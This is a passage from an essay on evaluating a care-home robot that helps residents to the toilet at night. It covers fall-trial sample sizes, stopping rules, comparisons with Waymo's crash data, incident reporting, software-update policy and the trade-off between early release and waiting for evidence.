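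Homes also need to count falls carefully. In the British trial, researchers who did not know which homes had the programme compared every participant's care plan with incident forms and records of ambulance visits and hospital admissions. A robot trial could copy this, but the robot might detect falls that staff in other homes would miss, such as when a woman slips at 3 a.m. and gets back into bed. The robot would then look dangerous because more falls were recorded in the homes that used it. Identical fall sensors in both groups would reduce this bias, and hospital-confirmed fractures would provide a check.

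Logan and colleagues tested a programme that gave care-home staff an hour of training and a checklist for reducing each resident's risk of falling. Between three and six months after randomisation, homes with the programme had 6.0 falls per 1,000 resident-days, compared with 10.4 in the others. If robot homes received similar training and the comparison homes did not, its benefit could mask injuries from the robot, so both groups should get the training.

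The researchers started their main count on day 91 to give staff time to learn. For a robot, the count should start on the first night, when staff and residents are least used to it. The British team did not record adverse events because it considered the programme low-risk. An evaluation of a machine that supports a frail person's weight should record them.

### How many homes the trial needs

Suppose residents normally have 5 falls per 1,000 resident-days, and the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6. With the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

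(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 + 0.006) ÷ (0.006 − 0.005)² ≈ 86,000 resident-days.

That is about 236 residents for a year. Homes where many residents die during the year can still contribute if new residents take their places and the trial also counts the new residents' days.

Outcomes for residents of the same home are correlated, which this calculation ignores. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of residents per home and ρ is the within-home correlation. With 50 residents per home and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, so each group needs about 470 residents, or ten homes.

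The inputs are illustrative. A rate of 5 falls per 1,000 resident-days is plausible but towards the lower end of published figures. *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection* (Gertner, Dvir and colleagues, 2026) used records from about 1,700 English care homes and found 1,249 falls per 1,000 residents a year, or about 3.4 per 1,000 resident-days. The comparison homes in the British trial had 10.4.

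The correlation of 0.02 may be too low. *Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls* used that value for a mobility score but planned for a multiplier of 3.2 for falls. *Protocol for a cluster randomised controlled trial to determine the effectiveness*, on pharmacist prescribing in care homes, cites earlier data with a correlation of up to 0.07.

| Assumptions, for a 20% rise in falls | Resident-days per group | Homes of 50 per group, for a year |
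|---|---|---|
| 5 falls, no correlation | 86,000 | 5 |
| 5 falls, correlation 0.02 | 171,000 | 10 |
| 5 falls, multiplier 3.2 | 276,000 | 16 |
| 5 falls, correlation 0.07 | 382,000 | 21 |
| 3.4 falls, correlation 0.02 | 251,000 | 14 |
| 10.4 falls, correlation 0.02 | 82,000 | 5 |

All of these figures are minimums because a few residents fall repeatedly, while the formula assumes that the variance of the number of falls per resident equals the mean. In the British trial, the mean was 0.89 and the standard deviation 2.60, so the variance (6.76) was 7.6 times the mean. Multiplying 236 residents by 7.6 gives about 1,800 per group, or 36 homes. Part of that spread reflects differences between homes, so applying both corrections in full would count those differences twice. Planners can also reduce the problem by recording each resident's falls for three months beforehand and adjusting for them.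 A realistic trial would probably still need several dozen homes, which is feasible since the British team recruited 84.

Measuring distress requires an even larger sample. *Non-pharmacological, psychosocial MAKS-s intervention for people with severe dementia in nursing homes* reports within-home correlations of 0.08 for behavioural symptoms and 0.14 for quality of life. With 50 residents per home, the sample would have to be about 4.9 and 7.9 times as large, respectively, as it would be without those correlations. Adding homes increases statistical power more than adding the same number of residents in existing homes.

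### Passing and stopping the trial

The robot should pass only if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its effect is below a 20% increase in falls. Finding no significant difference is not enough. If the robot had no effect on falls, a trial with about 94,000 resident-days per group would have an 80% chance of meeting this standard, before any correction for clustering.

Residents and relatives should help decide whether 20% is the right limit. In a home with 50 residents, a 20% rise from 5 to 6 falls per 1,000 resident-days would mean 18 extra falls a year. Gertner and colleagues found that 2.5% of falls with a recorded severity caused a major injury, so the home could expect roughly one extra major injury every two years.

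The trial could not measure major injuries precisely. If they occur at a rate of 0.125 per 1,000 resident-days (2.5% of 5), detecting a doubling would take about 188,000 resident-days per group, slightly more than the trial with ten homes per group would provide. Detecting a 20% rise would take about 3.5 million resident-days per group, or 9,500 residents followed for a year, which only monitoring after release could reach.

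Utah's rule of no serious adverse events would not work here either, because stopping at the first major injury would end almost any trial in a care home. With ten homes in each group, each group would have about 23 major injuries a year, or one every 16 days, even if the robot were harmless.

Under a better rule, if the robot was touching the injured resident, had just left her or had failed to pass on her call, the home would return to full supervision while independent investigators examined the logs. The monitoring committee would also compare injuries in the two groups every month, including those nobody had linked to the robot. Suppose 17 of the first 22 major injuries happened in homes with the robot. If injuries were independent and equally likely in both groups, the chance of a split at least that unfavourable to the robot would be less than 1%. The committee would need a stricter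 threshold than the usual 5%, because repeated checks give more chances for a false alarm.

### Limited release and Waymo's model

After a successful trial, the regulator could allow the robot in 100 homes with 50 residents each and compare them with 100 similar homes. A year would give each group 1.8 million resident-days, enough to detect a rise of about 30% in major injuries, before correcting for clustering. Staff would no longer accompany the robot, but an evaluator would review every injury, every ignored refusal and a random sample of trips.

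Waymo's crash data are the best-known example of comparing an autonomous machine with people on this scale. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo reports that they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The company counts crashes regardless of fault, just as a care trial should count every adverse event. It compares its cars with human drivers on similar roads, adjusts for where it drives most, and corrects for the roughly one-third of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

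The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, independently checked a smaller set of data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. This agrees with Waymo's own figure, which makes the result more convincing.

Care homes count falls but rarely count how often staff take residents to the toilet, so there is no fall rate per trip with staff to compare with the robot's. Homes might also give the robot their steadiest residents and leave the riskiest to staff, making the robot look safer than it is. Randomly assigning residents to the robot or to staff would avoid this problem, but Waymo's comparison with human drivers isn't randomised.

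Evaluators should report harm per resident-day as well as per trip because, as with mobility robots, more trips could mean more falls even if each trip were safer. Gertner and colleagues found that residents with more recorded toilet visits were more likely to fall, although illness could explain both. Evaluators should also look for harms that leave no visible damage, such as a resident spending an hour in a wet bed.

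Waymo's figures come from cars already in public service, so they cannot justify a first release. They also rest on a very large amount of driving, during which the cars had about 180 injury crashes. If a care robot injured someone once in 10,000 trips, seeing as many injuries would take about 1.8 million trips, or a year of use in about 350 homes at 14 trips a night.

### Public incident reports

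US rules require companies to report self-driving car crashes but not the miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Japan's accident database for care equipment also lacks usage figures. Makers of care robots should therefore publish monthly totals of resident-days and trips. Each report on a care robot should include the software version, the number of staff on duty, what the robot was doing and whether a worker had to step in. Homes should report serious events within 24 hours.

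Most of this information should go into fixed fields. The insurance institute's researchers had to read crash descriptions and decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. The abstract of their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. A short free-text account would still be useful, because fixed fields can't cover every hazard. The public version should leave out names and room numbers.

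### Software updates

In response to the San Francisco blackout, Waymo updated its whole fleet so that cars could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The update could prevent another backlog, but it also removes some human checks, so evidence from before it no longer fully applies. Earlier evidence about a care robot would also no longer fully apply if the robot stopped asking workers to confirm uncertain decisions.

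| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Does not affect behaviour near residents | New layout for staff reports | Record the version and check that nothing else changed |
| Affects sensing, movement or choices | New speech recognition or language model | All laboratory tests, then 3,000 supervised trips |
| Adds a task or a group of residents | Lifting people who cannot stand | All six stages, including a new trial |

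During the trial, the maker should freeze the software except for urgent safety fixes. If a fix changes how the robot supports people, the evaluators should analyse the periods before and after it separately, and may have to restart the count. A model that runs in the cloud needs particular attention because its supplier could change it overnight without telling the home. The robot should block unsupervised operation with any version that the regulator has not approved.

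The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says in *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* that independent experts check the state's pilots throughout their use. For the night robot, regular checks could catch gradual changes that happen without an update, such as brakes wearing down or staff starting to ignore its calls.

### Where workers are missing

The strongest objection to such an evaluation is that residents need help now. In a home with one night worker, a woman who waits 40 minutes for help to the toilet may get up alone and fall. The British trial took five years from the start of recruitment in November 2016 to the publication of its results in December 2021, by which time a robot's software would be obsolete. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes a similar argument for the state's own pilots. It says that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate mental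 health care, and that AI renewals of routine prescriptions could free clinicians for harder cases.

Delaying deployment can also cause harm. In a home with 50 residents, if the robot would reduce falls from 5 to 4 per 1,000 resident-days, a year's delay would mean about 18 avoidable falls. A year of premature use would cause the same number if the robot instead raised the rate to 6. Before a trial, nobody knows which is more likely. The argument for early release therefore depends on good reasons to expect a benefit, and a shortage of workers alone is not such a reason.

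Regulators can shorten the delay by matching the evaluation to the risk. The Utah office applies this principle by demanding more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

| Robot | Worst likely harm | Proportionate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Carries laundry along corridors | A collision or trip | Stages 1 to 3, a short supervised period and incident reports |
| Chats and gives reminders to drink | Distress, or a drink that nobody checks | The same, with staff still responsible for drinks |
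| Decides which residents get a night visit | A resident lies ill or injured for hours | All six stages, with regular rounds continuing at first |
| Steadies residents on the way to the toilet | A broken hip or death | All six stages |

The night robot could also start with easier tasks. It could switch on a dim light, bring the walking frame within reach and keep the woman company until a worker arrives, without supporting her weight. These tasks would need supervised testing, because a misplaced frame can cause a fall, but they might help residents while the full trial continues. The trial would put robots in half of the participating homes, and the others could receive them afterwards if the results were good.

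Public funding could speed up the rest of the evaluation. Regulators could recruit homes while laboratory tests are still running, collect the data monthly and publish the main results within weeks of the trial's last night. They could also pay for the staff that homes must keep during the trial, since many homes would otherwise have little reason to join.

The homes with the fewest workers would still be a poor place to start. They have the most to gain from a robot that works, but every safeguard in the night-call example ends with a call to a person. If nobody is free to answer, the woman who refuses the robot's help at 2 a.m. gets no help.
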